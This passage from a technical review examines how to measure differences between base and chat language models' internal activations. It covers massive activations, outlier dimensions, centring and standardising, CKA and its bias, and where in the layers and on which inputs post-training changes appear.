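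The peaks range from 122 in Qwen3.5-0.8B to 696,320 in the chat version of Gemma 3 27B. They don't consistently rise or fall in newer models. The peak fell from 17,664 in Qwen3-8B to 956 in the newer Qwen3.5-9B, but Gemma's peaks rose sharply between its second and third generations.

Chen and colleagues also compared three sizes of Qwen2.5 with their instruction-tuned versions:

| Model | Largest value, base | Largest value, instruct |
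|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7,968 | 7,968 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13,248 | 13,312 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 30,848 | 22,144 |

According to the paper, the high peaks in the middle layers hardly changed and the difference was in the late layers. The 32B figures fit this account, since the paper gives 22,144 for the base model too, at a representative layer. The instruct model therefore seems to have kept the earlier plateau and lost a higher late peak. Chen and colleagues attribute the change to supervised fine-tuning but acknowledge that the public instruct models may also have had preference training.

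These results are only indirect evidence that base and chat models share their most extreme values. A model-wide maximum doesn't identify the coordinate or token where it occurs, so the massive value could move to another token without changing the maximum.

### When extreme values exaggerate the change

Fine-tuning does sometimes change massive activations. Kissane and colleagues found this when they reused SAEs between base and chat models, and the SAEs failed on activations with unusual norms. These activations occurred at less than 1% of tokens in every model, but the errors spread when the researchers inserted the reconstructions into the running model. Sun and colleagues' work suggests that this happens because most later tokens attend to these positions, so an error there reaches the rest of the text.

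Kissane and colleagues rescaled Mistral-7B's activations to an average length of 64 and found that 0.19% were longer than 200 in the base model and 0.22% in the instruct model. In the base model, 63% of these long activations occurred at the marker that opens each text, 26% at first newlines and 11% at paragraph symbols. In the instruct model, 53% occurred at opening markers and 46% at newlines. The number of newlines with such long activations therefore roughly doubled, from about 49 to 101 per 100,000 tokens. Mixtral changed in the opposite direction in Sun and colleagues' examples.

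Qwen1.5 0.5B changed more. The proportion of extreme tokens rose from 0.05% in the base model to 0.17% in the chat model, or from about 49 tokens to 169. About 49 were opening markers in both models, and the other 120 or so in the chat model were new, all within the first ten positions of a text. In the first-generation Gemma 2B, the proportion was 0.19% in both versions, and every extreme token was an opening marker.

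When a token gains or loses a massive activation, its cosine similarity can fall close to zero even if every other coordinate stays the same. Suppose the base activation has a value of 2,000 in one coordinate, and its remaining coordinates have a norm of 64. If the chat activation has zero in that one coordinate and is otherwise identical, the cosine is 64 / 2,001, or 0.03. In a prompt of 50 tokens where the other 49 score 0.99, one such token lowers the average to 0.971. The effect is negligible in long texts but may matter in short chat prompts, which often contain several newlines.

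Squared error can exaggerate a change that doesn't affect the cosine. If the first token's activation grows from length 2,000 to 2,100 without changing direction, its cosine with the original is exactly 1 but its squared error is 10,000. An ordinary activation that stays at length 64 but changes direction, so that its cosine with the original is 0.96, has a squared error of about 328. The 5% increase in the first activation's length therefore adds as much squared error as the changes in about 30 ordinary tokens. The SAEs in Kissane and colleagues' experiment may have failed partly for this reason, since a small relative mismatch in a very long vector is a large absolute error.

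Adding an opening marker can also move massive activations. Sun and colleagues found that the activations stayed in place in Llama 2 7B and 13B, but some shifted onto the marker in Mixtral. If only one of the two models receives the marker, the comparison can show a difference that post-training didn't cause.

### Are the published base–chat cosines inflated?

No published test appears to compute cosines between base and chat activations both with and without the outlier coordinates. The claim that outlier values inflate the published cosines is therefore an inference from the arithmetic and from measurements on single models.

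Massive activations alone can't explain a high average over tokens. If one token in every 100 has a similarity of 1 and the average is 0.960, the other 99 average 0.9596. Only a component that is large on most tokens could inflate Chopra's figures for Gemma 3 1B by much. The short fine-tuning in that experiment had little opportunity to change such a component.

The very high peaks in Gemma 3 don't show that the 1B model has an outlier dimension. Chen and colleagues measured the 4B and 27B chat models, not the 1B, and a peak can come from a handful of tokens. The percentiles they report are too coarse to reveal an outlier dimension, because one coordinate out of Gemma 3 1B's 1,152 accounts for 0.09% of all values and would not show in a cut-off for the top 1%.

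A large value also raises the similarity less when the rest of the activation is long, as it can be in Gemma. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) measured average activation lengths in a 46-layer Gemma base model of about 940 at the first layer, 19,400 at layer 31 and 42,900 at the last. A coordinate with the value 5,000 would account for about 7% of the squared length at layer 31 and 1.4% at the last layer, which is too little to raise the cosine similarity noticeably.

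Cosines between different texts give better evidence. If the text-dependent parts of two unrelated texts' activations are perpendicular, the cosine between the activations equals $f$, the fraction of squared length in the shared part. If $f$ is 0.95, the lowest cosine between prompts in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, a base–chat cosine of 0.96 would mean a cosine of only 0.20 between the text-dependent parts. This illustrates how large the inflation could be, but it doesn't estimate the inflation in Chopra's figures, because activations at the last token of a prompt may be unusually alike.

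The closest experiment changed the prompt instead of the weights. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) compared a model's activations under its original prompt with those under prompt tuning, which adds learned vectors to the input, and prefix tuning, which adds them to the attention layers. It measured the cosine at layer 18, at the last prompt position, on 1,000 examples, before and after subtracting each condition's average activation. The subtraction lowered the cosine from 0.830 to 0.473 for prompt tuning and from 0.497 to 0.155 for prefix tuning. In a control that only added padding, the cosine after subtraction was still 0.845, so the subtraction doesn't destroy similarity in general.

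This shows that a shared component can hide large differences between two states of the same model. Outlier dimensions may not have been the cause, since subtracting the average removes every constant component, including one spread thinly over all coordinates. Fine-tuning the weights could also have different effects from altering the prompt.

Low cosines limit how strong the inflation can be. If the remaining coordinates don't point in opposite directions on balance, the measured cosine is at least $f$. In Nabi's comparison of Qwen3-0.6B before and after reinforcement learning, the average cosine at the last layer was 0.489. Under that assumption, the shared component held at most about half the squared length there on average. Galichin and colleagues found cosines below 0.9 on 13% to 17% of tokens, so by the same argument the shared component held less than 90% of the squared length on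 those tokens.

Nabi's results also give indirect evidence that outliers inflate the similarity. For each model, Nabi computed a concept direction as the difference between the average activations for mathematical and factual questions, which cancels any component that both classes share. The cosine between the two models' directions averaged 0.45 over the layers, compared with about 0.76 for the activations themselves. This gap could also arise if reinforcement learning changed the distinction between mathematical and factual questions more than the rest of the activation, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of outliers.

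The amount of inflation probably varies a lot between model families. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found maximum activation values of about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 30 to 40 in Llama 3 8B and a 7B OLMo model. In models with large values in the middle layers, one or two directions accounted for between 50% and 90% of the variance in those layers. In models whose values grew gradually, the variance was spread over hundreds of directions, so a few coordinates are less likely to dominate the cosine similarity. Sun and colleagues, however, did find massive activations in Llama 3 8B. The results may differ because the measurements used different tokens, since a measurement that skips the first token can miss massive activations.

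## Centring, standardising and CKA as corrections for outliers

The inflation varies so much between model families that no fixed adjustment can correct a published cosine similarity. Researchers have to transform the activations before comparing them, or use a measure that relies less on individual coordinates. All of these corrections discard some information, which sometimes includes a real change from post-training.

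### Subtracting the mean

Centring subtracts each model's average activation $\mu$ at a layer before taking the cosine:

$$\cos_c = \frac{(h^{\text{base}}-\mu^{\text{base}})\cdot(h^{\text{chat}}-\mu^{\text{chat}})}{\|h^{\text{base}}-\mu^{\text{base}}\|\;\|h^{\text{chat}}-\mu^{\text{chat}}\|}$$

Centring removes anything that is the same on every token. If two activations share only a constant value of 300 in one coordinate, as in the earlier example, centring lowers their cosine from 0.956 to 0.

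Centring does not change how much each coordinate varies. Timkey and van Schijndel found that one to three coordinates in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet varied so much between tokens that, even after centring, they still determined which pairs of tokens looked similar.

Subtracting each model's own mean also removes any change that affects every token equally. If post-training adds the same vector to every activation, the chat model's mean shifts by that vector, so subtracting the mean removes it and the centred cosine is exactly 1. A probe with a fixed threshold might still give different outputs. Subtracting the base model's mean from both models' activations keeps the shift in the comparison. Computing the cosine both ways shows how much of the change is uniform.

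Centring can create the kind of inflation it is meant to remove if the mean includes first tokens. In texts of 100 tokens, a value of 2,500 on the first token alone raises that coordinate's mean by 25, so centring leaves every other token with a value of about −25 there. This new shared component would add about 625 to the squared length of about 720 estimated earlier for ordinary tokens in Llama 2 7B, making up 46% of the total.

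### Standardising, deleting components and ranking

Standardising goes a step further and divides each centred coordinate by its standard deviation:

$$z_i = \frac{h_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

After standardising, a coordinate that varies by hundreds counts no more than one that varies by tenths. To test this and other corrections, Timkey and van Schijndel averaged each word's activations over 200 to 500 Wikipedia sentences, computed the similarity of 4,577 word pairs, and correlated the results with people's similarity ratings. Standardising worked best, and improved on raw cosine everywhere except BERT's early layers. The late layers had seemed to represent word meaning poorly when measured with raw cosine, but after correction they matched human ratings about as well as the middle layers, or better. The experiment compared words within one model, so it doesn't establish which correction is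 best for comparing a base model with its chat model.

The drawback of standardising is that it gives more weight to coordinates that hardly vary. A shift of 0.02 in a coordinate with a standard deviation of 0.01 counts as much as a shift of 20 in a coordinate with a standard deviation of 10, even if the small coordinate contains mostly noise. Using each model's own $\sigma_i$ also hides any change in a coordinate's spread, so it is safer to use the base model's values for both. Massive activations also distort $\sigma_i$. One value of 2,500 per 1,000 tokens gives a coordinate that otherwise varies little a standard deviation of 79, and dividing by 79 reduces its ordinary variation to almost nothing.

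Standardising works one coordinate at a time, so it misses a dominant direction that is spread thinly over many coordinates. Deleting principal components can catch it. The first principal component $p_1$ is the direction along which the activations vary most, $p_2$ is the direction of greatest variation perpendicular to $p_1$, and so on. One subtracts the mean and then the part of the activation along the top $D$ components:

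$$h' = (h-\mu) - \sum_{k=1}^{D} \big[p_k\cdot(h-\mu)\big]\,p_k$$

Mu and Viswanath, who proposed the method for word vectors, suggested setting $D$ to about a hundredth of the number of coordinates, or about 41 in a model with 4,096. Timkey and van Schijndel found that the results were very sensitive to this choice. Deleting seven components helped in most layers but not in the final layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2. In RoBERTa, deleting one worked better, while in GPT-2's final layer no value of $D$ helped significantly.

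The top components may also carry real content, such as whether a text is code or prose, and post-training could change those components. Computing the components separately for each model may remove different directions from each. Computing them once on the base model avoids this, but leaves any dominant direction that appeared only in post-training.

Rank correlation can be computed without averages over a corpus. It replaces each coordinate's value with its rank within the same activation, from 1 for the lowest to $d$ for the highest, and correlates the two sets of ranks. An outlier still gets the highest or lowest rank, but no coordinate can account for more than about $3/d$ of the sum of squares. For 768 coordinates that is 0.4%, so even XLNet's dominant coordinate could no longer dominate the result. In Timkey and van Schijndel's test, ranking improved the match with human ratings in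 every layer of every model, though often by less than standardising.

Ranking coordinates by value discards the size of a change. The largest coordinate can double without moving in the ranking, while tiny shifts among the many values near the middle can reorder hundreds of coordinates. Ranking also keeps the average pattern, so if the same coordinates tend to be high and the same ones low in every text, unrelated texts will still have similar rankings.

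### Leaving out first tokens and delimiters

Excluding full stops, newlines and the first token removes most massive activations but leaves outlier dimensions unchanged. A rule that drops all delimiters could also drop the position where the model prepares its answer, because the last token of a chat prompt is often a newline or a special marker.

A more targeted rule drops a position when its activation has an extremely large norm in either model. This excludes tokens that gained or lost a massive activation during post-training, such as those that caused the tripling Kissane and colleagues found in Qwen1.5 0.5B. The number of dropped positions should therefore be reported with the result.

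### What CKA measures

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares how two models arrange the same inputs relative to one another. Put the base model's activations for $n$ inputs in the rows of a matrix $X$, put the chat model's in $Y$, and subtract the mean of each column. Linear CKA is then

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. There is a more intuitive way to get the same number. For each model, make an $n \times n$ table of the dot products between all pairs of inputs, $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$, and take the cosine between the two tables as if each were one long vector.

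CKA lies between 0 and 1 but is not on the same scale as a cosine between activations. If the activations had only one coordinate, CKA would be the square of the ordinary correlation, so a correlation of 0.9 would give a CKA of 0.81.

CKA stays the same if one adds a constant vector to all of a model's activations, multiplies them all by the same number, or rotates or reflects the space. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026), which uses CKA to compare a model's activations for one query under different system prompts, describes activations with a score of 1 as identical up to uniform scaling and an orthogonal transformation. Like centring, CKA removes the constant part of an outlier dimension, but it does not remove the variance, because stretching a single coordinate changes the score.

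Rotation doesn't change CKA because it leaves the table of dot products unchanged. If $Y = XR$ for a rotation $R$, then $YY^\top = XRR^\top X^\top = XX^\top$, and CKA is exactly 1. After a large rotation, a probe trained on $X$ would still fail on $Y$, as McCann's SAEs did, because its direction did not rotate with the activations. A new probe trained on $Y$ would do as well as the original did on $X$. Reusing a probe depends much more on whether each vector stayed where it was, which cosine similarity measures, than on whether the inputs kept their relative arrangement, which CKA measures.

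The orthogonal Procrustes distance helps distinguish a rotation from other changes. It is the squared distance that remains between two models' activations after one set is rotated or reflected to match the other as closely as possible. If this is much smaller than the squared distance without any rotation, a change of axes explains most of the difference. The comparison requires many more inputs than coordinates, because otherwise a rotation can fit almost anything.

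### Two ways CKA can mislead

CKA weights each principal component by the square of its variance. For example, if activations have one component with variance 100 and 1,000 components with variance 0.1 each, the small components hold half of the total variance. Deleting all 1,000 small components gives a CKA of 0.9995 between the original activations and the remainder, while deleting only the large component gives 0.03.

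Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, observed this insensitivity in BERT. They deleted principal components from the last layer, smallest first, and measured how well a linear probe could classify the sentiment of film reviews from what remained. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the distance between BERT models trained from different random seeds. CKA reached that threshold only after they had deleted 97% of the components, when the probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63% (chance is 50%). The Procrustes distance reached it after they had deleted about 85%, when accuracy was 70%.

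A measure based on canonical correlations, which matches the most correlated directions in the two models, responded earlier still, at about 55%. But it gave a larger distance between layer 7 of two models with different random seeds than between layer 7 and any other layer of the same model. Ding and colleagues favoured the Procrustes distance as a compromise.

A low CKA is also ambiguous, because a change in one dominant coordinate can produce it. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) calls a low value "definitive evidence" that the relations between inputs have fundamentally changed. That claim is too strong for a model with large outlier dimensions.

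The other failure comes from having too few inputs. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, a paper on identifying which model another was derived from, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) generated two unrelated sets of random vectors, each with 200 samples and 8,192 coordinates. The CKA between the two sets was 0.976. Random vectors in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the tables of dot products for any two such sets look alike, with large values on the diagonal, where each vector is multiplied by itself, and small values elsewhere.

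For random vectors like these, CKA is roughly $d/(d+n)$, which here is 8,192 / 8,392, or 0.976. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 74,000 samples. Real activations vary mostly along far fewer directions, so the bias is usually smaller.

The remedy is to set the diagonals of both tables to zero, giving $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$, and to use an unbiased estimate of their overlap:

$$\text{HSIC}_u(K,L) = \frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\text{tr}(\tilde K\tilde L) + \frac{(\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\mathbf 1)(\mathbf 1^\top\tilde L\mathbf 1)}{(n-1)(n-2)} - \frac{2}{n-2}\,\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\tilde L\mathbf 1\right]$$

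Here $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones, and HSIC is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion. Debiased CKA is $\text{HSIC}_u(K,L)$ divided by the square root of $\text{HSIC}_u(K,K)\,\text{HSIC}_u(L,L)$. It was 0.001 on Tang and colleagues' random data. *StructLens* (2026) uses the same estimator to compare layers within a model.

Averaging over many small comparisons doesn't remove the bias, because every comparison has it. This matters for papers like *The System Prompt Illusion*, which computes CKA over the tokens of one query at a time and then averages over 100 queries. Without debiasing, 50 random vectors with 4,096 coordinates would have a CKA of about 0.99 with 50 unrelated ones.

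### Baselines for a similarity score

The baseline cosine between different tokens in the same model should get the same correction as the base–chat cosine. After centring, this baseline averages close to 0. For CKA, one can shuffle the inputs to pair each text's base activation with another text's chat activation. The result should be near 0, and a shuffled score well above 0 is due to bias from the small sample.

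Neighbouring layers of the same model provide a more demanding comparison. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, computed centred cosines between adjacent layers over 10 million tokens and found higher values in larger models. This is partly because many layers add little to the residual stream. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* found that in Llama 3.1 70B, the layers' contributions shrink sharply relative to the stream around the middle of the network and grow again only in the last few layers.

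If a layer adds a perpendicular vector a tenth as long as the residual stream vector, the cosine between the activations before and after the layer is 0.995. A cosine of 0.995 between the base and chat models' activations at that layer would mean that post-training had moved the activations about as far as one layer does.

The adjacent-layer curve can't replace a direct comparison of the two models. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) plotted this curve for the base and instruct versions of LLaDA-8B, a model that fills in masked tokens over several steps. Both curves were high and had broadly similar shapes. But each curve compares a model only with itself, so two models could have the same curve and very different activations.

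Comparing fine-tuning runs that differ only in their random seed shows how much of a change is due to chance. In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, models fine-tuned on clean data with different seeds had a CKA of at least 0.890. The CKA between models fine-tuned on clean data and models fine-tuned on corrupted data was 0.11 to 0.42.

A baseline from a single pair of seeds may not be enough when training is unstable. With 40% of the sentiment labels flipped, Llama 2 7B reached accuracies of 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2% on three different seeds. Developers usually release only one run of each chat model, so outsiders can't compute this baseline for most public base–chat pairs.

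### Base and fine-tuned models after correction

No published study appears to recompute a large base–chat comparison, such as Galichin and colleagues' on 10 million tokens, under all of these corrections. The closest is Tang and colleagues' test of base and instruct models from seven families, including Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, OLMo 2 7B and three Qwen models. They ran the models on 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and compared layer 18 activations at the last token.

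| Models compared | Average CKA | Average debiased CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Base and instruct, same family | 0.843 | 0.801 |
| Different families | 0.718 | 0.646 |

Debiasing lowered both averages and left the base–chat average 0.155 above the average for unrelated pairs. On a scale where the average unrelated pair is 0 and a perfect match is 1, the average base–chat pair would be at 0.44. The two groups also overlapped. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.674 with its instruct version and 0.685 with the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, a separately trained model. Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen2.5-7B come from the same developer, so similar training data may explain some of their similarity.

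In practice, the low end of the CKA scale is well above 0. In a related test on only the seven base models, debiased CKA between families averaged 0.69. It still averaged 0.46 after the researchers replaced all the weights with random ones, so even untrained networks arrange the same 200 questions somewhat similarly.

These results give much weaker support than raw cosines above 0.95 to the idea that fine-tuning changes representations only slightly. But they cover one position in each of 200 questions, and debiasing does not correct for outlier dimensions with high variance, which could have raised or lowered the scores.

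Iyer and Shani (2026), in *Every Part Has Its Role*, measured a milder intervention. They continued training Llama-3-8B on next-token prediction, rather than chat tuning it, using scientific abstracts, news and YouTube comments. In some versions they added copies of sentences with words replaced by related ones. The final-layer CKA with the original model averaged 0.773 to 0.786 across the analysed versions with replacements, and 0.796 in control versions that repeated the original sentences, so most of the drop from 1 came from the further training itself. Scores in earlier layers would probably be higher, because Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, fully fine-tuned four models on six datasets and found the largest changes in representational geometry in roughly the last tenth of the layers.

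Iyer and Shani also trained new probes to tell nouns, verbs and adjectives apart. In the final layer, the probes were about 1.5 percentage points more accurate in the control versions than in the original model, although CKA had fallen to about 0.8. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, the probe lost 17 points while CKA barely changed. CKA is therefore a poor guide to how well a newly trained probe will work and, because it ignores rotations, an even poorer guide to whether an old probe will still work.

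## Which layers and which inputs show the most change

In most measurements, the activations of a base model and its chat model differ more in the later layers than in the early ones. Every layer passes on the differences it received from earlier layers, so this pattern doesn't show that training changed the later layers' weights more. The gap also depends on the text. The same two models can have nearly identical activations on a news article and quite different ones on a request.

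### How differences build up through the layers

Let $F_l$ be everything that layer $l$ adds to the residual stream, and let $\delta_l$ be the chat activations minus the base activations after that layer. Then

$$\delta_l = \delta_{l-1} + \big[F_l^{\text{chat}}(h_{l-1}^{\text{chat}}) - F_l^{\text{chat}}(h_{l-1}^{\text{base}})\big] + \big[F_l^{\text{chat}}(h_{l-1}^{\text{base}}) - F_l^{\text{base}}(h_{l-1}^{\text{base}})\big]$$

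The term $\delta_{l-1}$ is the gap that reaches the layer, which the stream carries forward unchanged. The next bracket compares the same weights on different inputs, so it measures how the chat layer responds to that gap. Both terms are inherited change. The last bracket compares different weights on the same input, so it measures the change that the layer adds.

To separate the new change a layer introduces from its response to changes inherited from earlier layers, a researcher can run the base model on a text, save its activations at all positions just before layer $l$, and feed them into layer $l$ of the chat model. The new change is the difference between what the chat layer and the base layer add to this same input. Subtracting it from the total difference between what the two layers add when each model runs normally leaves the chat layer's response to the inherited changes. Feeding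 chat activations into the base layer gives another valid split, and the two splits can disagree because layers are not linear.

Suppose that fine-tuning makes every layer add a difference equal to 2% of the activation's length, and that layers don't respond to differences from earlier layers. After one layer, the cosine between the two models' activations is 0.9998. After 25 layers, if the differences are all perpendicular, the total gap grows with the square root of the number of layers and reaches 10%, for a cosine of 0.995. If they all point the same way, it reaches 50%, for a cosine of 0.875. The gap grows with depth in both cases, although every layer changed by the same amount.

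The residual stream also grows with depth, which has the opposite effect. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* reports rapid growth in Llama 3.1 70B. If later layers double the length of both models' activations by adding the same perpendicular vector to each, the difference between the activations halves relative to their length, and a cosine similarity of 0.90 rises to 0.975. Cosine similarity can therefore rise again in later layers even if no layer undoes the earlier change.

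### Chopra's measurements at three depths

Chopra measured the cosine before and after fine-tuning at three of the 26 layers in Gemma 3 1B. These are the values at the end of training:

| Fine-tuning task | Layer 7 | Layer 13 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI (2,000 examples) | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.960 |
| GSM8K (2,000 examples) | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.968 |
| WildJailbreak (2,000 examples) | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.980 |
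| Tool calling (50 examples) | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.976 |

The similarity falls with depth on every task. For MultiNLI, the gap is about 9% of an activation's length at layer 7, 13% at layer 13 and 28% at layer 22.

If every layer added an equal change perpendicular to the existing gap, the cosine would fall from 0.996 at layer 7 to 0.993 at layer 13 and 0.987 at layer 22. This fits the early part of the curve, but the measured value at layer 22 is 0.960. Equal changes could still produce 0.960 if those after layer 13 partly aligned with the existing gap, since full alignment would lower the cosine to about 0.91. The later layers' weights may also have changed more, or those layers may amplify the gap from earlier layers. Another possibility is that a component shared by all tokens makes up less of the activation at layer 22 and so masks less of the change. Measurements at three layers are not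 enough to distinguish these explanations.

The form of the change also differs with depth. Chopra subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and looked for the directions along which these differences varied most. The top direction accounted for 68% to 89% of the variance at layer 7, depending on the task, but only 17% to 33% at layer 22. Chopra interprets this as a broad shift in early layers and more varied changes later. Massive activations could produce the same result, because a few very long vectors can dominate the variance even if their lengths change only slightly.

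Chopra also claims, based on a count of SAE features, that safety tuning affects earlier layers more, unlike the other tasks. Chopra nudged the original activations along each direction of change and recorded which features switched on or off. For each direction that switched unusually many features, Chopra then listed the ten features it switched most often. The safety copy, tuned on WildJailbreak, had 30 listed features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22, while the other copies had at least as many at layer 22 as at layer 7. The raw cosines don't support the claim, because by that measure the safety copy also changed most at layer 22.

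Each outlier direction contributes ten features, so the counts of 30 and 10 represent three directions and one. This difference is small, comes from one training run on one model, and depends on where Chopra set the outlier threshold. The count is also a poor measure of the size of the change, because it excludes features that ordinary directions switched.

### Late activations and middle-layer weights

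Studies using other measures, such as Li and colleagues' comparison of representational geometry, also found the largest changes near the output. In *Unraveling Babel*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and 70B, and Mistral-7B. They divided the neurons of each MLP into 256 groups and recorded how often each group was among roughly the most active tenth in the whole network. In all four pairs and all nine languages they tested, these frequencies changed much more in the last layer than in any other.

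The weight changes that matter for performance may be in the middle layers. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape LLM Alignment Quality* (2025) measured how much supervised fine-tuning changed each layer's weights in a range of models. The size of the change correlated most strongly with accuracy gains at around 60% of the model's depth, though this doesn't show that the middle layers caused the gains. Weight changes in the middle layers were also the most similar across models.

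A large activation gap near the output can come from important weight changes in the middle layers, because those changes affect the activations of every later layer. A curve of cosine similarity by layer therefore can't show which layers learned the new behaviour. The source of the gap makes little difference for reusing a probe, since the probe takes the whole activation as input.

### Web text and instruction prompts

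The clearest evidence that the depth profile depends on the input comes from *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*. It compares models through nearest neighbours, so the models don't need to share coordinate axes. The researchers ran a model on 2,048 web texts and took the activation at the last token of each. For every text, they found the ten other texts with the most similar activations at a given layer, then checked how many of those ten were also neighbours at a layer of another model:

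$$A_{ij} = \frac{1}{10\,n}\sum_{x}\big|N_i(x)\cap N_j(x)\big|$$

Here $n$ is the number of texts, $N_i(x)$ is the set of ten neighbours of text $x$ at layer $i$ of one model, and $N_j(x)$ is the set at layer $j$ of the other. The affinity matrix contains this score for every pair of layers. A score of 1 means that every text has the same ten neighbours at both layers, and random neighbours would score about 0.005.

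If two models process text in the same sequence of stages, the high scores lie along the diagonal of the matrix, which pairs layers at similar depths. In one example, layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B shared seven of a text's ten neighbours, while layers 10 and 30 of the Llama model shared none.

In a comparison of the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B, corresponding layers had very similar representations at all depths when the input was web text. On prompts from a dataset that tests instruction following, the similarity was much lower in the later layers.

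The strong diagonal on web text is limited evidence of preservation, since all pairs among the 24 models in the study had one, including models from different companies. The contrast between the two kinds of input is more informative, although it comes from one base–chat pair. Instruction prompts might also lower agreement between two unrelated base models, and testing this would show how much of the drop is due to instruction tuning. Using only the last token probably makes the drop larger, because that is where the model starts generating its answer.

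Similarity measured on web text therefore tends to understate the change on the inputs that post-training targeted, which is consistent with what Merchant and colleagues found in BERT. A probe meant to detect harmful requests in a chat model will run on user requests in a chat template, so comparing the base and chat models on encyclopedia articles could overstate how well the probe transfers between them.

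### Why the middle layers can show the largest change

Galichin and colleagues found that the median share of tokens with a cosine below 0.9 was highest at the middle layer, at 17.1%, compared with about 13% at the early and late layers. This suggests that the gap does not always widen towards the output.

Galichin and colleagues' results don't contradict the Gemma 2 9B result, however, because they used pretraining text, on which the later layers of the Gemma 2 9B pair also stayed similar. The late layer they measured was at about 75% of the model's depth on average, and in Gemma 2 2B it was layer 17 of 26. They didn't measure the last quarter, where Li and colleagues and Liu and colleagues saw the largest changes.

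The peak in the middle is also small. Each figure is a median over six pairs at one depth, and the median can come from different pairs at different depths. The medians could therefore peak in the middle even if the share of strongly changed tokens doesn't peak there in most pairs. If the peak is real, one possible explanation is that the residual stream grows as later layers add content that both models share.

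### Text that the model wrote itself

A chat model may also process its own responses differently from other text. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) examines how Llama 3.1 70B represents uncertainty. It groups activations by properties such as how surprising the latest token was and how uncertain the model was about the next one, then averages each group. It does this for the base model on web text and for the chat model on conversations in which that model wrote the assistant's turns.

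In both models, the averages formed an ordered curve from low to high uncertainty. After centring, the cosine between the two models' matching averages was close to zero in all 80 layers, not just the late ones. CKA was 0.2 to 0.5, so the curves kept part of their shape but pointed in different directions. This difference is much larger than one would infer from any of the raw cosines between activations.

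Most of the measured difference between base and chat activations may come from the text the models read rather than from their weights. G. and Lindsey ran a control using only the chat model and one conversation format. The chat model wrote the assistant's turns in one condition, and Qwen2.5-3B wrote them in the other. The average activations from the two conditions were nearly as close to perpendicular as those from the base and chat models. A researcher who collects base activations on web text and chat activations on the chat model's own responses will mix the effect of fine-tuning with the effect of the text, and the effect of the text could be larger.

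The groups contain different kinds of tokens, which complicates the comparison. On its own responses, the chat model was almost certain of most next tokens, with a median entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of 0.02, compared with 1.74 on web text. Tokens it is moderately uncertain about are common in web text but rare in its own responses, where they may mark something unusual, such as a choice of topic. The averages also capture only the part of the activation that varies with uncertainty, so they don't show that whole activations are perpendicular.

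In the same study, chat models' predictions were also less uncertain on their own text than on text from other models. This difference was essentially absent in models of about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion. If it reflects how the models process their own text internally, measurements on small models could miss part of the change from fine-tuning.

### Layer use in Llama 3.1 70B

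How much fine-tuning changes a layer is a separate question from what the model uses that layer for. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* tested how layers are used by skipping one at a time in Llama 3.1 70B on mathematics questions from GSM8K. The researchers skipped the layer only at the earlier tokens of a text, then measured how much the later layers' contributions and the model's predictions changed at the tokens that followed.

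In the base model, skipping a layer in the first half had a large effect on later tokens, while skipping one in the second half had hardly any, apart from a few special layers at the top. The second half mainly refined the prediction for the current token. In the instruction-tuned version, all layers seemed to matter somewhat more for future predictions, but the contrast between the two halves remained, and the paper concluded that instruction tuning had no influence on this pattern.

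This is evidence that instruction tuning did not reorganise the network, at least on the few mathematics questions tested. The activations may still have changed, because the late layers could produce very different vectors and still only refine the next prediction.

The result also helps explain why late-layer changes might be common. Post-training changes which tokens the model writes, and the model chooses them in its late layers. These layers have little influence on later tokens, so a change there has to recur at each position, whereas a change in the first half of the layers can spread through attention to the rest of the text.

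The same paper fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic for 10,000 steps to see whether this would make the model use more of its layers for later tokens. On average it appeared to, but on individual questions the effect was mostly limited to the one or two tokens just before the prediction.

### Template tokens and the start of a response

A disproportionate share of the change seems to occur at the template tokens that mark where each turn begins and ends. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) used a crosscoder, a type of SAE trained on two models at once, to find features that existed only in the chat model. Of these, 40% were active mainly on template tokens.

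The researchers then tested how much of the chat model's behaviour depends on those positions. They built a hybrid with the chat model's activations at template tokens and the base model's everywhere else. They compared its predictions with the chat model's using KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of predictions are identical. The divergence was 0.239 over the full response and 0.507 over the first nine tokens, excluding the very first, which the hybrid predicts almost perfectly by construction.

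This restored the chat model's predictions at least as well as adding back the most chat-specific half of the crosscoder's features. The paper concludes that much of the chat behaviour is concentrated in the template tokens. The remaining mismatch is mostly early in the response, where the response becomes an answer, a refusal or a request for clarification.

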